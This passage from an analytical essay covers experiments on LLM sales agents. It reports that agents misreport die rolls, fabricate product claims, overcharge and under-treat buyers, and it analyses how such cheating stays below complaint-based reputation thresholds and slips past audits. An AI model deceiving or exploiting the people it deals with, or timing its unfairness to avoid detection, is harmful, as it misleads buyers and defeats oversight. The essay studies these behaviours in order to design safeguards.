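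The two results probably differ because the GPT-5.1 sellers' only objective was fairness, while the merchants also had to win customers. A real business will usually want its agent to make money, so the merchants' position seems more typical. But the merchants ran on older or smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3.

Köbis and colleagues also added reminders to people's instructions. A general statement that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity reduced cheating somewhat. The most effective reminder appeared directly after the user's request and told the model that it was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. Such a reminder has to name the particular kind of cheating, so, like any other list of rules, it doesn't cover what it leaves out.

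Fairness can also reduce the principal's earnings. In the markets without reputation, sellers with no set objective earned 2.04 per round on average, while sellers whose only objective was fairness earned roughly nothing (−0.01). A company that can choose its agent's disposition therefore has a reason to choose a less fair one, or to override the disposition the developer trained into it.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

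Disclosing that an agent is an AI could help people protect themselves only a little, because models and their instructions differ so much that people still can't infer much about how the agent will treat them. Disclosure also disadvantages honest users, since people have been slightly less generous towards someone whose decisions an AI makes.

Telling people the agent's objective seems more useful. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran one-shot credence-goods markets with human buyers, in which human sellers could let a language model decide for them and choose its objective. The two most popular objectives were maximising the seller's own payoff and the total payoff of both sides. When buyers could see the objective, sellers who had chosen the total payoff attracted customers away from both selfish models and human sellers, and the market became much more efficient.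 The efficiency gain disappeared when the objective was secret.

This is more encouraging than the die-roll experiments, because many people chose a considerate objective when they could have chosen a selfish one. But the buyers could trust the objective they were shown. In an ordinary market, a seller could announce a considerate objective and give the agent a selfish one, and Erlei accepts that disclosure may need some regulation to be credible. Somebody would have to check the agent's actual instructions, and the model might still not follow them.

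### Reputation when victims don't know they are victims

A reputation system keeps a lasting record of an agent's conduct, so an agent that cheats loses customers later. Yang and colleagues designed one for their merchants that relies only on buyers' complaints, because a platform usually can't check whether a product is waterproof or organic. The system ignores a low level of complaints so that mistaken ones don't hurt honest merchants. It penalises complaints above that level more heavily when the merchant has a high rating.

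The weakness is that people complain only about unfairness they notice. Suppose 30% of misled buyers complain, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform tolerates a complaint rate of up to 7.5%. A merchant who misleads a share *f* of buyers stays within the limit as long as

0.30*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*) ≤ 0.075, or *f* ≤ 10%.

But if misled buyers never realise what happened, they complain no more often than anyone else, and the complaint rate stays at 5% even if the merchant misleads everybody. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their system breaks down when complaints from misled buyers can't be told apart from mistaken ones, and hidden unfairness creates that situation.

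A falling reputation may not be enough to make a model more honest. In the simulation, the penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. They became more honest only if, after their rating dropped, they also received a note with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. A version of the note that stayed in memory reduced fabrication by about 60 percentage points in the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points in the others.

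Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the merchants lied when there was no penalty and held back when lying lost them sales. But merchants who faced no penalty never received that note, though some received a more general one. The note may have worked partly as a hint to stop lying, whatever happened to sales. Either way, we can use the detection condition to work out when unfairness is profitable, but a language model may not act on it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a chance to punish others likewise did not increase cooperation among language models of any size tested.

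Being able to recognise sellers from earlier rounds helped buyers little in Erlei and Meub's markets. Under-treatment by sellers without a set objective fell from 99.8% to 86.7%, but overcharging rose from 61.5% to 100%. Buyers earned more overall with these sellers, but with sellers told to maximise their own payoff, they earned only about a third of what they did when sellers were anonymous. They kept returning to sellers who had cheated them as long as the price was low. Unlike buyers in a market with public reviews, they also couldn't learn from each other.

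### Auditing many deals at once

One buyer can't tell whether an extra $2.68 is unfair or just an ordinary variation in price. Someone who sees many deals has a better chance. Suppose prices for comparable items typically vary by $10 around a known fair average. Over 100 deals, the uncertainty in the agent's average price is

$10/√100 = $1,

so a steady excess of $2.68 would stand out. The scale that makes small gains profitable also makes them easier to find, provided that somebody collects the records.

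In Project Deal, Anthropic found a disadvantage that the participants had missed, but only because it had run the same market four times with different models. An auditor of a real market would have to find closely comparable deals or send in test buyers whose needs it knows in advance. Test buyers would be especially useful for credence goods, because ordinary sales records may not show what the customer needed.

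An unusual price also doesn't prove misconduct. Opus's advantage would look suspicious in such an audit even if it came entirely from better bargaining. An audit can show which agents to investigate, but someone has to read their negotiations to see whether they misled anyone.

Doing fewer audits saves money, but heavier penalties may not make up for the lost audits. The inspection game, a standard model of enforcement, suggests why. Suppose an audit costs $10 and finding an unfair deal is worth $200 to the auditor. Auditing is worthwhile only if more than 5% of deals are unfair. If agents respond to the risk of an audit, unfairness settles at that 5%, whatever the penalty. A heavier penalty only reduces the number of audits needed to keep it there.

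*Finite Population Dynamics* finds that the size of the penalty can matter again when the model allows for chance in a limited population, and that moderate penalties then carry the greatest risk that offending takes over. A regulator could avoid the original problem by committing to audit a fixed share of deals. If it audits 6% and recognises every unfair one, a $50 penalty is enough to deter someone who responds to penalties from taking an unfair gain of $2.68.

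### Making principals responsible

The people and companies who use AI agents are more likely to respond to penalties than the agents are, and they receive the money the agents make. It therefore makes sense to hold them responsible for what their agents do, even if they never asked for anything unfair. Otherwise, they can tell an agent to pursue profit, avoid looking at how it does so, and keep the proceeds. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

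Sharing responsibility between several parties can backfire. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) studies contests in which a manager and a contestant can both cheat and may share the fine. Moving part of a large fine to the manager stops the manager from cheating and leaves the contestant with a share that is still enough to deter them. If the fine is small, the contestant may start cheating before the manager stops. Similarly, a law that divided a small fine between the company that developed a model and the business that used it could leave each with a share too small to deter it.

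Responsibility also doesn't make unfairness easier to detect. In Erlei and Meub's one-shot markets, a rule requiring sellers to solve the buyer's problem ended under-treatment, and every buyer took part. But the rule didn't cover prices, and sellers who weren't told to consider the buyer still overcharged when they could. A duty not to overcharge would have been much harder to enforce, because the buyer couldn't tell which treatment she had received.

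A duty to let buyers verify what they receive might help more. In the repeated markets without verification, sellers who cared only about fairness earned nothing, while those with no set objective earned about 2 per round. When buyers could see which treatment a seller had used, the fair sellers earned 0.85 and the others 0.69. All the sellers in each market had the same objective, so these figures don't show that a fair seller would beat an unfair one in direct competition. Even with verification, the sellers with no set objective gave the cheap treatment to practically every buyer with a big problem. But verification removed most of their profit from this, which gives a principal less reason to prefer an unfair agent.
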